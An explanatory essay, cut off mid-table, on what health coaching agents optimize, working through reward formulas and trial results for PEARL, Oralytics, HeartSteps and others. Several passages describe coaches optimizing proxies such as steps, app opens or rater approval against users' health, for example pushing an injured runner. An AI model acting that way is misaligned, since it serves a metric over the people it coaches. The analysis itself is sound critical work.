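# What personalized health coaching agents optimize, and how to find out

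## What a health coaching agent is and what it could be optimizing

A health coaching agent is software that uses sensor data from a person's watch, ring or phone to decide what health advice or prompt to give, and when. The advice can be a one-line lock-screen message suggesting a walk, or a long typed conversation about why someone sleeps badly.

A health coaching agent's objective is whatever its choices tend to increase, whether or not anyone wrote it down. The objective may be the user's health, or it may be a proxy, a measurable quantity such as daily steps that stands in for health. If the proxy can rise while the user's health stays the same or gets worse, the objective is misaligned. Finding out whether a given coach has a misaligned objective takes some knowledge of how these systems work.

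### From sensor to message and back

A trial at Google called PEARL shows the whole loop in a fairly simple form. In *A Personalized Exercise Assistant Using Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Hegde and colleagues (2026) describe a system that sent Fitbit users one message a day. The tracker senses motion, and software converts it into a step count. At midnight the system takes in each user's age, survey answers about obstacles to exercise, steps over the past week and whether they are trending up, and reactions to earlier messages. By 5 a.m. it has picked one of twelve options, each combining one of six themes (such as planning or social opportunity) with one of two delivery times. The app then shows a message drawn at random from the chosen theme, and the user may or may not walk in response.

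Then the tracker counts steps for 24 hours, and the system compares the count with what that person used to walk on the same kind of day before the study. Someone who usually walks 5,000 steps and now walks 6,000 gets a score of 0.2. This score is the reward, the number a learning algorithm is built to maximize. Once a week the system refits its model on everyone's accumulated data, and the new model picks the next messages from twelve options, which do not include sending nothing. Lee and colleagues call the reward a proxy for physical activity.

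Errors enter early in this loop. Consumer wearables measure heart rate to within about 3%, according to the review *Keeping Pace with Wearables*, and they measure heart rate variability (the variation in time between beats) well at rest but less accurately in motion. Calorie estimates are much less accurate. *A guide to consumer-grade wearables in cardiovascular clinical care and population health* cites a finding that no brand came within 3% of the true value more than 13% of the time. A watch on its charger records no steps, which can look like inactivity.

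An accurate reading does not settle how to interpret it. *The Narrative Machine* (Shaywitz, 2026) describes a runner whose tracker reported a heart rate variability of 60, which meant nothing to him until a language model included it in an account of his sleep and training. Shaywitz, who works in the industry, notes that many wearable measurements track health across populations. It is far less established that a low reading and a bad night mean this particular person should skip today's hard workout.

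Researchers use standard terms for the parts of this loop. A decision point is a moment when the system chooses whether and how to intervene. The proximal outcome is what researchers measure soon afterwards, and the distal outcome is the later result the program is meant to achieve. *Missing data in microrandomized trials* describes a program for people quitting smoking that was studied in a micro-randomized trial, which randomizes each participant again at every decision point. Every two hours, the phone could suggest an easy coping strategy, a harder one, or nothing. The proximal outcome was use of coping strategies in the past hour, and the distal outcome was seven straight days without smoking by week 12.

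PEARL is an algorithm that selects messages from a fixed menu, and its reward is a formula that an outsider can read. HeartSteps, a research app for physical activity, uses the same kind of algorithm. *A Diffusion-Model Subpopulation Digital Twin for Mobile Health Deployment* (2026) explains that the app's algorithm sets the probability of sending a suggestion based on the time of day, recent activity and the weather.

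A language-model coach instead converses in free text. *The Anatomy of a Personal Health Agent* (Heydari, Gu and colleagues, 2025) describes a research prototype built at Google in which one component analyzes the wearable data, another supplies medical knowledge, and a third coaches the user by helping set goals, asking about obstacles and tracking progress. Such a coach has no menu of twelve options, and it need not contain anything equivalent to a daily step reward. *Tailored Behavior-Change Messaging for Physical Activity* (2025) merges the two designs by combining a language model with a contextual bandit, a learning algorithm that picks the action with the best expected immediate reward in the present context.

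### Four places where an objective can sit

An agent's objective is most visible in the reward of its decision algorithm, and designers have chosen quite different rewards. A table in Lee, Hegde and colleagues (2025), *A Personalized Exercise Assistant using Reinforcement Learning (PEARL)*, an earlier version of the trial report, lists near-term outcomes from earlier systems and trials. They include steps in the 30 minutes after a suggestion, satisfaction after an exercise session, and the fraction of prescribed pills taken. Zhao (2026), in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, calls the reward in mobile health "frequently a short-term behavioral proxy" and notes that a reward for taking medicine may not reflect whether the medicine helps.

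A language-model coach may have no such reward, but its training still shaped its behavior. Developers first train a model to predict text and then adjust it, commonly by having people or other models rate its answers. The model tends to produce more of whatever the raters prefer. If they prefer answers that sound caring and specific, the coach will drift toward sounding that way, whether or not its advice is good. Patel and Thng (2025) report in *How we are building the personal health coach* that Google's product coach went through more than a million human annotations. The company describes these as evaluation, which leaves their exact role in training open.

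A coach could also be optimizing the metric its product team uses to choose between versions. The team typically shows version A to some users and version B to others, then keeps the one that scores better. The obvious things to count are log-ins, clicks and time in the app. Eiselt, Kirkendall and colleagues (2026) argue in *Achieving clinically meaningful outcomes in digital health* that many developers mistake such numbers for impact. The team's repeated choices can optimize the coach for the metric even if the coach contains no learning algorithm.

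Revenue could also shape what a coach optimizes. Google's coach is a feature of a paid tier (Persaud, 2026, *Don't like Google Health's AI Coach?*). A company that relies on subscriptions gains when people renew, and they may renew because the coach helps them or because they have come to feel they can't manage without it.

An invented case shows how steps, rater approval, daily opens and revenue can favor different replies. A woman signed up to walk more, and after four months she walks forty minutes a day out of habit. One wet evening, after five hours' sleep the night before, she asks the coach whether she can skip her walk. A step reward goes up if the coach talks her into walking. Raters would probably like a kind reply that agrees with her. If the product team counts daily opens, it will favor a version that adds a recovery check-in for her to fill out before bed. Revenue rises if she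 concludes that her habit depends on the coach and renews in the spring. The most useful answer for her might be that one missed walk is harmless and that she no longer needs to ask, but that answer wouldn't clearly raise any of the four measures.

These places don't carry equal authority, because the people who choose between versions also choose which reward function ships. A team that selects versions by daily opens could release an algorithm with a flawless step-count reward because its messages happen to bring people back to the app. Inspecting the reward alone would not reveal that. Zhao rightly asks developers to document who chose the objective and whose outcomes count, since the reward formula contains neither fact.

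### From a message to an illness avoided

A coaching message can improve health through a chain of effects. The message leads the person to use the app, using the app changes their behavior, the new behavior improves a bodily measure, and the improved measure prevents illness. If the message works only through this chain, its effect on illness is roughly the product of the effects at each link, so it has no effect if any one link has none.

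Engagement means using the product, such as opening the app, replying or wearing the device, while adherence means doing what the program prescribes, such as walking the planned amount. *Measuring Engagement in eHealth and mHealth Behavior Change Interventions* notes that writers often confuse the two. Cole-Lewis, Ezeanochie and Turgiss (2019), in *Understanding Health Behavior Technology Engagement*, make a similar distinction between "Little e", using the app, and "Big E", performing the health behavior. They argue that Little e is necessary because people can't benefit from a program they never see, but that it produces Big E only if the content is good.

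**Message to app use.** People tend to stop using health apps; Eiselt and colleagues cite a median 90-day retention below 10% for commercial ones. Prompting more often may make this worse. *Causal DAG-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term Physical Activity Maintenance* (Liu, Cho and colleagues, 2026) presents an algorithm designed around two opposing effects of a prompt. A suggestion gets someone moving and improves how they feel about exercise by the end of the week. But badly timed suggestions make the app seem less useful, which worsens how the person feels about exercise by the end of the following week. These effects are expert assumptions encoded in the paper's causal diagram, not findings. If they are roughly right, a reward that covers only the 24 hours after a prompt captures much of the benefit and little of the harm.

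Time spent in an app predicts clinical change only weakly, according to Eiselt and colleagues. In *Bloom* (2025), a four-week study of a language-model coach, people with the coach made more varied and more personalized exercise plans than the comparison group. Daily exercise rose by about 13 minutes overall, but the coached group gained about 2 minutes less than the comparison group, a difference well within the margin of error. Some studies measure app use but not the behavior it is meant to change. *Designing m-Health interventions for precision mental health support* (Bidargaddi, Schrader and colleagues, 2020) describes a trial with 1,255 app users in which the proximal outcome was use of the app's self-reflection exercise within 24 hours. That outcome is reasonable to study, but it doesn't show whether anyone felt better.

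**Behavior to bodily measure.** Finkelstein, Haaland and colleagues (2016), in *Effectiveness of activity trackers with and without incentives to increase physical activity*, randomized 800 employees in Singapore to no tracker, a Fitbit, a Fitbit plus cash for reaching weekly step targets, or a Fitbit plus donations to charity. After six months, the cash group did 29 more minutes of moderate-to-vigorous activity a week than the group without trackers. Weight, blood pressure and the other health outcomes did not improve at six or twelve months. The researchers had judged beforehand that gains under 30 minutes a week were unlikely to produce meaningful health improvements, so the increase in activity may have been too small to improve health.

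Whether improving a bodily measure prevents illness depends on which illness is counted. Look AHEAD tested an intensive weight-loss program in overweight and obese people with type 2 diabetes. The program lowered weight and blood sugar more than diabetes education did, but after a decade it had not reduced heart attacks, strokes and other cardiovascular events. It did reduce advanced kidney disease, depression and hospital stays, as AHDB Online's *Weight Loss Intervention Fails to Reduce Cardiovascular Events in Type 2 Diabetes* reports.

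Designers mostly optimize outcomes near the start of the chain because data on them arrive quickly. A reward needs a value every day or every hour, and no one can observe that soon whether a person will avoid a heart attack years from now. *Nonparametric Estimation of Optimal Stochastic Just-In-Time Adaptive Interventions for Distal Outcomes* (2026) points out that drug use at six months often matters more than use the next day, yet learning methods commonly base their rewards on next-day use.

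### Goodhart's law

The general form of the problem is called Goodhart's law. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) gives the usual wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

*The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarizes David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant's taxonomy of four ways that optimizing a proxy can fail to serve the goal. In the regressional case, the proxy is the goal plus some error, so selecting the highest step counts partly selects for miscounts. In the extremal case, the relation between proxy and goal changes at the far end of the scale. Going from 3,000 to 6,000 steps a day may affect health differently than going from 20,000 to 23,000. Finkelstein and colleagues counted at most 20,000 steps a day toward payment, to prevent injuries. In the causal case, the proxy and goal merely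 occur together. Healthy people walk more partly because they are healthy, so making an ill person walk more won't reproduce all of the difference. In the adversarial case, somebody games the number, for instance by clipping the tracker to a dog. The Singapore trial had participants sign an oath that the steps they were paid for were their own.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak law, under which pushing a measure too far is useless for the goal, from a strong law, under which it does harm. They write the measure as M = G + D, where G is the true goal and D is the discrepancy, and prove that the outcome depends on how often very large discrepancies occur (the tail of D). If huge discrepancies are vanishingly rare, a very high M still tends to mean a good G. If they are merely uncommon, the highest values of M come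 mostly from D, and pursuing them can harm the goal.

How much an agent can influence the measure it optimizes also matters. PEARL's algorithm could send one dismissible message a day, and after two months its users walked about 210 more steps a day than people who got no messages. A system with so little influence has little room to raise step counts without improving health, but a coach that writes someone's whole training plan has much more.

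### What "the user's health" could mean

To say that a proxy departs from the user's health, we first have to define "the user's health". It could mean at least three things: health as sensors or a clinic would measure it, the goal the user set, or what the user would endorse if they knew the facts and had time to think.

A runner is six weeks from a marathon, and her knee has ached for ten days. Her plan calls for a 28-kilometer run on Sunday. Her watch data suggest she should do it, since her estimated fitness is rising and her resting heart rate is falling, but the watch can't measure pain. A physiotherapist's examination would also count as measured health, and it might well show that she shouldn't run. Research systems have the same gap as the watch. *Just-in-Time Adaptive Interventions for Behavior Change in Physiological Health Outcomes*, a systematic review, found that systems that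 time their prompts to the user's state relied mainly on motion data, and few asked about pain.

In January she entered a goal of finishing in under four hours. That goal favors a compromise, perhaps a week on the bike and then a shorter long run, to get her to the start line in shape. But on reflection, if someone laid out the odds that her knee gets worse, she might withdraw because she would rather still be running at sixty, or she might decide that this race is worth a winter of knee trouble.

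Each reading has a weakness as a benchmark. Measured health is the easiest to check, but it omits whatever nobody measures, including things the user values more than fitness. *‘The coach suggested I ditch my dog’* (Blake, 2026) reports a complaint of this kind about Fitbit's coach. A stated goal respects the user's choice, but it can be out of date or dangerous, as when an underweight person asks to lose more weight. Reflective endorsement is probably closest to what people mean by their own good, but it is the hardest to observe, and a company can easily substitute a flattering guess.

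The practical way to judge a coach is to choose the benchmark before looking at the results, and to count injuries and pain as part of measured health. If the coach pushes the runner through Sunday's run to keep her weekly distance on schedule, and she ends up injured, out of the race and sorry she listened, then it has failed on all three readings, and it is hard to rebut the charge that its objective is misaligned. If it keeps her on course for the marathon but harms her knee somewhat, it has served her stated goal, though sensor data can't show whether that was the right goal to serve.

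## Reading the reward of a system that chooses messages

A published reward is the easiest part of a coaching agent to inspect, because it is a formula and anyone can put numbers into it. The reader first needs to find out what it counts, over how many minutes or days, and against what baseline. Identifying what it omits takes longer, since papers seldom list that.

### PEARL's reward, worked by hand

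The reward in PEARL, Google's trial of daily exercise messages, takes one line. Let y be the steps a user takes in the 24 hours after a message, and b the user's usual count for that kind of day. Then

reward = (y − b) / b

Lee and colleagues compute b from the 30 days before the study, with separate averages for weekdays and weekends and for morning and afternoon messages. If a user walks 600 steps more than usual after a message, the reward is 0.12 when the usual count is 5,000 and 0.24 when it is 2,500.

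The same 600 steps therefore count double for the less active person. This is easy to defend, since extra walking probably does more for people who barely walk, but it makes the score sensitive to small baselines. A user who averages 1,000 steps on weekend days and walks 4,000 at a street market scores 3.0, as much as 25 days that each score 0.12. Because the score has a floor of −1 but no ceiling, a few such days can strongly affect the model when the system refits it.

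Messages go out at 6 a.m. or 3 p.m., so the 24-hour windows after them can overlap. If a user gets one message at 3 p.m. on Monday and the next at 6 a.m. on Tuesday, any walking between 6 a.m. and 3 p.m. on Tuesday counts toward both. Across thousands of users this probably does little harm, but it makes each message's effect harder to measure.

Because b comes from before the study, anything that makes everyone walk more, such as spring weather, also raises the reward. This increase cancels out when the algorithm compares its twelve options, but it means that a positive average reward doesn't prove the messages work. And since the algorithm has no option to send nothing, it can learn which message works best for a user but not whether the user would do better without one.

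PEARL's reward formula counts only steps. An hour on an exercise bike adds almost nothing to it, while a walk on a sore ankle counts in full. Users could give each message a thumbs up or down, but the model used those ratings only as inputs for predicting steps, so it would still favor a message that people disliked if it got them walking. When a company says its coach "learns from your feedback", it may mean only that feedback helps the system predict its reward, not that feedback is part of the reward. In PEARL, the ratings were not among the important inputs, and the strongest were the user's earlier step patterns, weight and age.

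The reward also leaves out anything that happens after the 24 hours, such as whether the user switches off notifications the following week or still walks once the study ends. The type of algorithm makes that omission more serious.

### Why a contextual bandit ignores later effects

PEARL's algorithm is a contextual bandit. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", slang for a slot machine. A gambler faces a row of machines with unknown payouts and has to find the best one while playing. *Designing digital health interventions with causal inference and multi-armed bandits* (Švihrová, Dei Rossi and colleagues, 2025) describes the gambler's dilemma of whether to exploit the machine that has paid best so far or explore others that might pay better. A contextual bandit also uses facts about the situation, so its choice for a 30-year-old on a Monday can differ from its choice for a 60-year-old on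 a Sunday.

PEARL explores using epsilon-greedy, a common rule that sometimes picks the option the model rates highest and sometimes picks one of the twelve options at random. It is unclear how often it did each. Lee and colleagues write that the random pick has probability ε and that they set ε to 0.7 or 0.8, which would make most messages random. But they also write that a lower ε means more exploration, which is true only if ε is the probability of following the model.

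Whatever the mix, the algorithm compares options by the immediate reward expected from each. In an invented example, a message gets someone to walk 300 extra steps today, but it is one message too many that week, and the irritated person walks 40 fewer steps a day for the next ten days. The message has reduced the person's total by 100 steps, but the bandit credits it with 300. The 400 lost steps appear in the data as lower rewards on later days and count against the messages sent on those days.

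A fuller kind of reinforcement learning would handle this, because it values an action by the immediate reward plus the value of the situation the action leads to. Trella, Zhang and colleagues (2022) point out in *Reward Design For An Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm Supporting Oral Self-Care* that in a pure contextual bandit the second part is the same for every action, so it drops out of the comparison. The algorithm in effect assumes that today's message can't affect the user's situation tomorrow.

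Bandits also usually assume that each option's average reward stays the same over time. Švihrová and colleagues say this assumption typically fails in behavior change programs, where people get used to messages. PEARL gives its model the user's last seven days of steps, which helps the model adjust after a user has changed but doesn't help it predict the changes its own messages will cause.

Designers know all this and use bandits anyway, mainly because they have little data. A ten-week program with two decisions a day yields 140 data points per person, most of them noisy. Learning how each message changes the person's future state means estimating many more quantities from the same data. Trella and colleagues also wanted an algorithm that would run unattended, because a team can't easily rewrite its software during a clinical trial. These are good reasons, but designers who use a bandit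 can account for later harm only through the reward.

### What PEARL's users did

Google enrolled 13,463 adult Fitbit users in the United States between February and June 2024. All had reported fewer than 8,000 steps a day. A computer put each of them at random into one of four groups for 60 days:

- The control group got no study messages, though Fitbit's standard reminders to move continued.
- The random group got one message a day, with a random theme and delivery time.
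- The fixed group got one a day too, weighted toward the obstacles each person had reported in an entry survey.
- The bandit group got the message that PEARL's algorithm picked.

The analysis covers 7,711 of the 13,463 people, which is 57%, although the paper gives 68.0%. The others had withdrawn, turned out not to meet the entry criteria, or had recorded too little data. To be included, a person needed at least seven days with 500 or more steps in each month. People who stop wearing a tracker may differ from those who keep it on. The people analyzed were 86% women and 42 years old on average.

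In the first month, the bandit group's daily steps rose by 296 more than the control group's, and in the second month by 210 more. This rough check uses the average daily steps that Lee and colleagues report, and the last two columns below are calculated from them by subtraction.

| Group | Month before | Month 1 | Month 2 | Change by month 1 | Change by month 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 5,659.8 | 6,050.0 | 5,948.6 | +390.2 | +288.8 |
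| Random | 5,594.2 | 6,061.2 | 5,947.6 | +467.0 | +353.4 |
| Fixed | 5,615.2 | 6,054.8 | 5,969.4 | +439.6 | +354.2 |
| Bandit | 5,606.3 | 6,282.2 | 6,096.3 | +675.9 | +490.0 |

The bandit group's change in steps exceeded the control group's by 285.7 in month 1 and 201.2 in month 2. The paper's regression estimates are about ten steps higher in each month, a trivial difference compared with standard errors of around 80.

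The table also shows why a before-and-after figure for the bandit group alone could mislead. That group gained 490 steps by month 2, but the control group, which got no study messages, gained more than half as much. Better weather and joining a walking study may each explain some of the control group's gain.

None of the trial's four primary comparisons at month 2 was statistically significant. The bandit group gained 147 steps more than the random group and 135 more than the fixed group. The random group gained 63 more than the control group, and the changes in the fixed and random groups differed by 12. The comparison that was significant, bandit against control, is not among the four listed in the paper's methods, although the abstract presents it as a primary analysis.

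The trial gives fairly good evidence that the bandit's messages beat no messages for two months. The evidence that learning helped more than sending any reasonable message is weaker. In month 1 the bandit beat random selection by 218 steps and the fixed rule by 238. Both differences were statistically significant, but they were secondary results. By month 2 they had shrunk enough that they could be due to chance. The trial was designed to detect a difference of 200 steps, so it could easily miss a real one of 140.

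Google registered the trial retrospectively, so outsiders can't use the registration to confirm that the researchers chose their primary comparisons before they saw the data. That is little reason to suspect those comparisons, since a team that picked them afterwards would hardly pick four that failed. It is a better reason for caution about the secondary results.

Lee and colleagues blame the fading effect partly on the reward. They write that such an algorithm "strictly optimizes what it is incentivized to treat as 'good'", and that a reward with no term for future retention can't penalize the algorithm for neglecting it. They want later versions to balance immediate response against lasting habit. It is uncertain whether the effect faded, because the fall from 296 to 210 is small relative to the noise in the estimates, and a day-by-day model showed no clear decline in the bandit group's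 advantage over the control group. Their point about the reward holds either way, because it follows from the reward formula.

### When the reward is opening the app

PEARL at least rewards a health behavior, whereas LowSalt4Life 2, a trial for people with high blood pressure, rewards use of its app. *Practical considerations when designing an online learning algorithm* (Gonzalez, Abbott and colleagues, 2025) describes the design. The app helps people find low-salt food and uses the phone's location to detect when they arrive at a grocery store or restaurant. In one arm of the trial, a contextual bandit then decides whether to send a notification. The reward is 1 if the person opens the app within 30 minutes and 0 if not.

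The trial aims to reduce salt intake, but its reward doesn't measure salt intake. Gonzalez and colleagues defend the choice on practical grounds. No sensor can tell whether someone has just put low-salt soup in the cart. Asking people each time would burden them and leave many gaps, and the answers might not be accurate. Laboratory measures of sodium can't be tied to a single shopping trip. The phone automatically records when someone opens the app, and people who open it in a store are often looking up a low-salt alternative. The half hour is a compromise, long enough to catch a look at the app and short enough to exclude most unrelated ones.

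Gonzalez and colleagues also state that app use "will no longer be a good proxy" by the last month of the program. In the first months, choosing low-salt food isn't yet routine, so opening the app is a fair sign that the person is thinking about salt. By the last month, someone for whom the program has worked may pick the low-salt soup without opening the app. That person scores 0, the same as someone who ignores the notification and buys the salty soup.

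They accept this because the mistake leads the algorithm to send fewer messages than it should, and by then people may be tired of messages anyway. That seems right for this system, because its algorithm controls only whether a notification goes out, so misjudging a successful user just means not sending one. The same reward would be much worse for a team choosing which features to build, because a feature that taught people to shop without the app would score lower than one that kept them looking things up in it.

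The notification can also raise the reward directly, without involving salt, because it prompts people to open the app. A higher score shows that the prompt got people to do so. It is easy to read too much into opens, as results from *NudgeRank*, a system that sent daily activity messages through a health app, illustrate. *NudgeRank* (2024) reports that people who opened none of its messages over 12 weeks averaged 2,491 steps a day, while those who opened three or more averaged 4,445, or 78% more. But people who got the messages walked only about 6% more than people who got none. Unless very few users opened anything, most of the 78% gap must come from differences between people who open messages about exercise and people who don't.

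The LowSalt4Life 2 researchers judge the program by dietary sodium, which they measure separately from the reward, a safeguard that a commercial product might lack. *Patient and Clinician Attitudes Toward Mobile Health Apps* (James, Krein and colleagues, 2026) gives the trial's size as 200 people with the personalized app and 200 in the control arm. It also mentions an eight-week pilot in which people with the app and its notifications cut their sodium more than people with no app. The pilot result is encouraging about the app as a whole, but it doesn't show that more openings mean less salt. Gonzalez and colleagues plan to examine whether the proxy was suitable once the trial is over.

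### A cost for each message

Gonzalez and colleagues call bandits "myopic" and suggest subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever the system sends a message. Oralytics, an app that prompts people at risk of dental disease to brush their teeth, already does this. A sensor in the toothbrush measures each brushing session, and twice a day the algorithm decides whether to send a prompt.

Trella and colleagues begin with a score for brushing quality, which is the number of seconds spent brushing minus the seconds spent pressing too hard, up to a limit of 180. Someone who brushes for 130 seconds and presses too hard for 20 of them scores 110. Dentists recommend 120 seconds, and because of the limit, pushing people past 180 doesn't raise the score. The limit is a simple answer to the extremal form of Goodhart's law, and PEARL's reward has no comparable feature.

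The reward is this quality score minus a cost, which applies only when the system sends a prompt. There are two possible charges, and the team planned to set each at 100:

- The first applies if the person has been brushing well (a recent average above 111) and has received prompts at more than about half of recent decision points.
- The second applies to anyone who has received prompts at more than about 80% of them.

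Suppose someone has been averaging 120 and has received prompts 60% of the time. If they brush at 120 again, the reward is 20 if the system sent another prompt and 120 if it didn't. A prompt would have to add more than 100 points to be worth sending, but the limit of 180 leaves room for only 60. The penalty therefore nearly rules out prompting people who are doing fine. For someone who brushes for 30 seconds and has had few prompts, the penalty is zero.

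The team treats the quality score as the true target and the reward as a tool for reaching it, and it judges the algorithm by quality alone. Anyone reading a reward with penalties should look for that distinction, because without a separate target nobody can tell whether the penalties helped.

In simulations, the algorithm with no cost did worst in every setting the team tried. But the simulated users became less responsive when they crossed certain thresholds of brushing and recent prompts, and the same thresholds triggered the cost. The team had to assume how people would respond to prompts, because the brushing data behind the simulation came from 13 people who had never received one. The simulations therefore show only that the cost helps if the team is right about what annoys people.

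*A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) later reported on real use of Oralytics by 79 people for 70 days each, with usable data from 72. The algorithm learned that a prompt was worth sending in the evening to someone who had been brushing poorly, had received few prompts and had not opened the app the day before. It learned not to send one in the morning to someone who was already brushing almost ideally, had received prompts nearly half the time and had opened the app.

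In a third situation, a poor brusher in the morning who had already received several prompts, the algorithm also appeared to have learned that prompts help. But when the researchers reran the trial 500 times in a simulation where prompts had no effect in that situation, the same pattern appeared by chance. It is useful to ask for the same check from any company that says its coach "learned" what works for someone. Even where the learning is real, it is about what raises the reward, which includes a penalty for sending prompts. The paper does not report whether Oralytics improved people's brushing overall.

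The cost term is the same for everyone, though some people mind prompts much more than others. The quality score omits how evenly people brush across the mouth, because the sensor captured that in only about 82% of sessions in a pilot study. A person could therefore score 120 by brushing only the front teeth for two minutes. The reward also leaves out gum disease, cavities, and whether the person still brushes well after day 70.

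### Estimating the burden from data

Oralytics sets in advance how much it penalizes sending a message, whereas the learning algorithm in the second version of HeartSteps, the walking app, estimates the penalty as it runs. *Personalized HeartSteps* (Liao, Greenewald and colleagues, 2019) describes this algorithm, which decides five times a day whether to suggest some activity. Its reward is the logarithm of the steps in the next 30 minutes. Going from 100 steps to 200 therefore earns as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000, so a single very long walk can't dominate the reward as it can in PEARL.

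The algorithm also tracks how much the app has been bothering the user, with a number called the dosage. At every decision point it multiplies the dosage by 0.95 and adds 1 if any suggestion has gone out since the previous decision point. A suggestion's contribution halves after 13 or 14 decision points, a little under three days. If a user got a suggestion every time, the dosage would approach 20.

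The algorithm uses the dosage to predict how much one more suggestion would reduce future steps, and it updates that prediction every night. It favors sending when the expected gain over the next half hour is larger than the predicted loss. The final decision still involves chance, with the probability of sending kept between 10% and 80% so that the system keeps learning and researchers can analyze the data afterwards. If the predicted loss were always zero, the algorithm would be an ordinary bandit.

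This repair has better empirical support than the Oralytics cost because it is based on data from people who had received suggestions. Among 37 users of the first version of HeartSteps, suggestions appeared to work less well after a run of recent ones. Liao and colleagues built simulated users from those data, and their algorithm earned more total reward than a standard bandit for 29 of the 37. Their algorithm also had protection against errors in predicting how many steps users would take without a suggestion, so the comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from counting the burden.

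In a pilot with eight real users, the algorithm was slow to adjust when suggestions became less effective for one participant. This person had responded strongly to suggestions and received many of them. Their estimated effect began to fall around July 10, but the probability of sending one didn't really start to drop until July 16. At five decisions a day, the delay gave the algorithm about 30 chances to send an increasingly unwelcome suggestion. Another participant showed no sign of responding to suggestions but still had a 20% to 40% chance of receiving one at each decision. Liao and colleagues report both cases and say they were revising the algorithm in response.

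Even a prompt correction would cover only one kind of later harm. In the model, suggestions affect the future only through the dosage, so a badly timed message reduces future reward by the same amount as a well-timed one. Future reward is measured in half-hour step counts. If a suggestion moves someone's walk from two o'clock to noon, and two o'clock falls outside the window after the next decision point, the walk counts as a gain. The people in this trial had raised blood pressure, but the reward does not include blood pressure.

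### Rewarding how exercise feels

All of these repairs keep the original target and make the algorithm optimize it more carefully. In ADAPT, a cardiac rehabilitation trial due to start in fall 2026, Liu and colleagues instead reward their algorithm for a weekly questionnaire score of how the person feels about being physically active. They reason that people who enjoy exercise tend to keep doing it. Earlier studies have found this association, but it doesn't prove that improving how people feel about exercise will make it a habit.

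About 75 patients will use the system for 36 weeks. It can send a suggestion twice a day from Monday to Saturday, so twelve decisions share one score at the end of the week. It is hard to tell which decisions affected the score, especially since some effects take another week to appear.

This algorithm does look ahead, and its designers set how far with a discount factor, the weight that next week's score gets relative to this week's. With a factor of 0.5, a score four weeks away gets a weight of about 0.06. With 0.9, it gets about 0.66. In simulations, the larger factor gave better results over the 36 weeks, as one would expect if giving later scores too little weight is part of the problem. A reader who finds a discount factor in a published reward can do the same calculation to see how quickly the weight on the user's later scores shrinks.

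Although the 0.9 factor made the standard version look further ahead, that version did no better than sending suggestions at random half the time. This held in all three simulated settings, which ranged from weak effects of suggestions to strong ones. The only version that beat random sending divided each weekly score among the twelve decisions, using measurements taken soon after each decision, including steps over the next four hours. The improvement was small except where the simulated effects were strong.

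The system thus still uses short-term steps, although it was designed to get away from them. They now help to explain the weekly score and have no value of their own. But the algorithm learns most readily about suggestions that work by getting people to walk within four hours. It would be much harder for it to credit a suggestion that slowly changed how someone felt about exercise but led to no extra walking that afternoon.

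The target is also partly an estimate. When a patient skips the questionnaire or gets a shorter one, the system infers the score from other data, such as steps and the patient's answers about how they expect activity to feel. If that inference is wrong, the algorithm will optimize for the wrong score. The reward also omits much of what a cardiac patient would care about, including fitness, heart attacks and hospital stays. It doesn't even include the amount of exercise, so a patient who came to like activity but did very little of it would score well. The score can hardly rise for someone who already loves exercise, and Liu and colleagues left seven such people out of the data used for their simulator.

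ADAPT's reward is probably the closest of these to what a user would endorse on reflection. But the system receives a score weekly at best, and between scores it relies on its designers' assumptions about how people behave.

### Whether the published reward is the one that ran

A formula in a paper describes a system at one moment. The Oralytics team wrote in 2022 that it would reconsider its two penalties of 100 as more data came in, so a reader needs to check whether the later trial used the same values.

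Software failures can also change how a system chooses messages. During the Oralytics trial, the service that ran the algorithm went down in November 2023, affecting 23 participants, and again in January 2024, affecting 24. Their phones fell back on schedules the system had made earlier. In other failures, the system sent prompts with a 50% probability, regardless of the person's state. The team had planned these fallbacks in advance and reported each incident.

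In *Reproducible workflow for online AI in digital health*, Ghosh, Gullapalli and colleagues (2025) recommend that developers log every decision and keep every version of the code, so that someone can later check whether the system makes the same decision when given the same recorded situation. They describe these algorithms as maximizing a function chosen beforehand, such as engagement or behavior change. The surrounding software can be identical in both cases, so someone checking a commercial coach would ask for the dated reward code for each release and a sample of logged decisions to run through it.

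## Working out the objective of a language-model coach

A coach that converses in free text usually has no formula like PEARL's, and its makers may never have written down what a good outcome for the user is. But they have made many choices that influence its answers, and an outsider can often find out some of them.

### What takes the place of a reward

When a developer trains a language model on people's ratings, the raters usually compare pairs of answers and mark the better one, and a second model learns to predict their choices. The developer then trains the first model to produce answers that the second one scores highly. This score is a general reward for answers that a rater would prefer, whether the question is about tax, poetry or a sore knee. Another language model, called an autorater, can also rate answers using written criteria. Either way, the rating normally happens long before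 anyone could know whether the advice worked.

The company that builds the coach then adds written instructions, which the model receives with every conversation and users normally don't see. A line such as "always mention last night's sleep" is easy to add and immediately changes how the coach behaves. The company also gives the model tools, such as software that fetches sleep records or runs a calculation. A coach that can look up steps and sleep, but not pain or working hours, will tend to talk about steps and sleep.

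An outsider can often learn the most from the tests a team uses to choose between versions of the coach, because developers like to publish them. For each measure, it helps to ask what would raise it, whether that would also make the user healthier, and whether the team changed the coach because of the result, since a score affects the coach only if someone acts on it.

This kind of inference has limits. A model can behave in ways that no test selected for, and a team with crude measures can still produce a good coach, since raters generally like correct advice. The tests can still indicate which way a coach is likely to drift when helping the user and pleasing the user require different answers.

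### What Google scored its research coach on

Heydari and colleagues describe the tests of their Personal Health Agent in unusual detail. The system has a data science agent, a domain expert agent, a health coach agent, and an orchestrator that decides which of them leads. All four run on Gemini 2.0, a Google language model that the team did not retrain, so anything specific to this coach comes from its instructions, its tools and how work is divided among the agents.

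Drawing on interviews with 11 experts, the team built the coach agent around six skills, including finding out the user's goal and listening actively. In early trials, a coach that ran on a single long prompt either gave advice too soon or kept asking questions, so the team added one module to decide when to make a recommendation and another to decide when to wrap up. The team's stated purpose for this structure was to "enhance user engagement and satisfaction". The team also mentions lasting behavior change, but engagement and satisfaction are closer to what it went on to measure.

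For most of the tests in this table, the baseline was Gemini, either with a general instruction to act as a helpful coach or with no added framework. The last two rows compare the full three-part system with two other designs. The right-hand column is an interpretation.

| Measure | Result | How a system could raise it without improving health |
|---|---|---|
| 2,145 exam questions, mostly medical (domain expert agent) | 83.6% correct, against 81.8% | Know more, but fail to use it in conversation |
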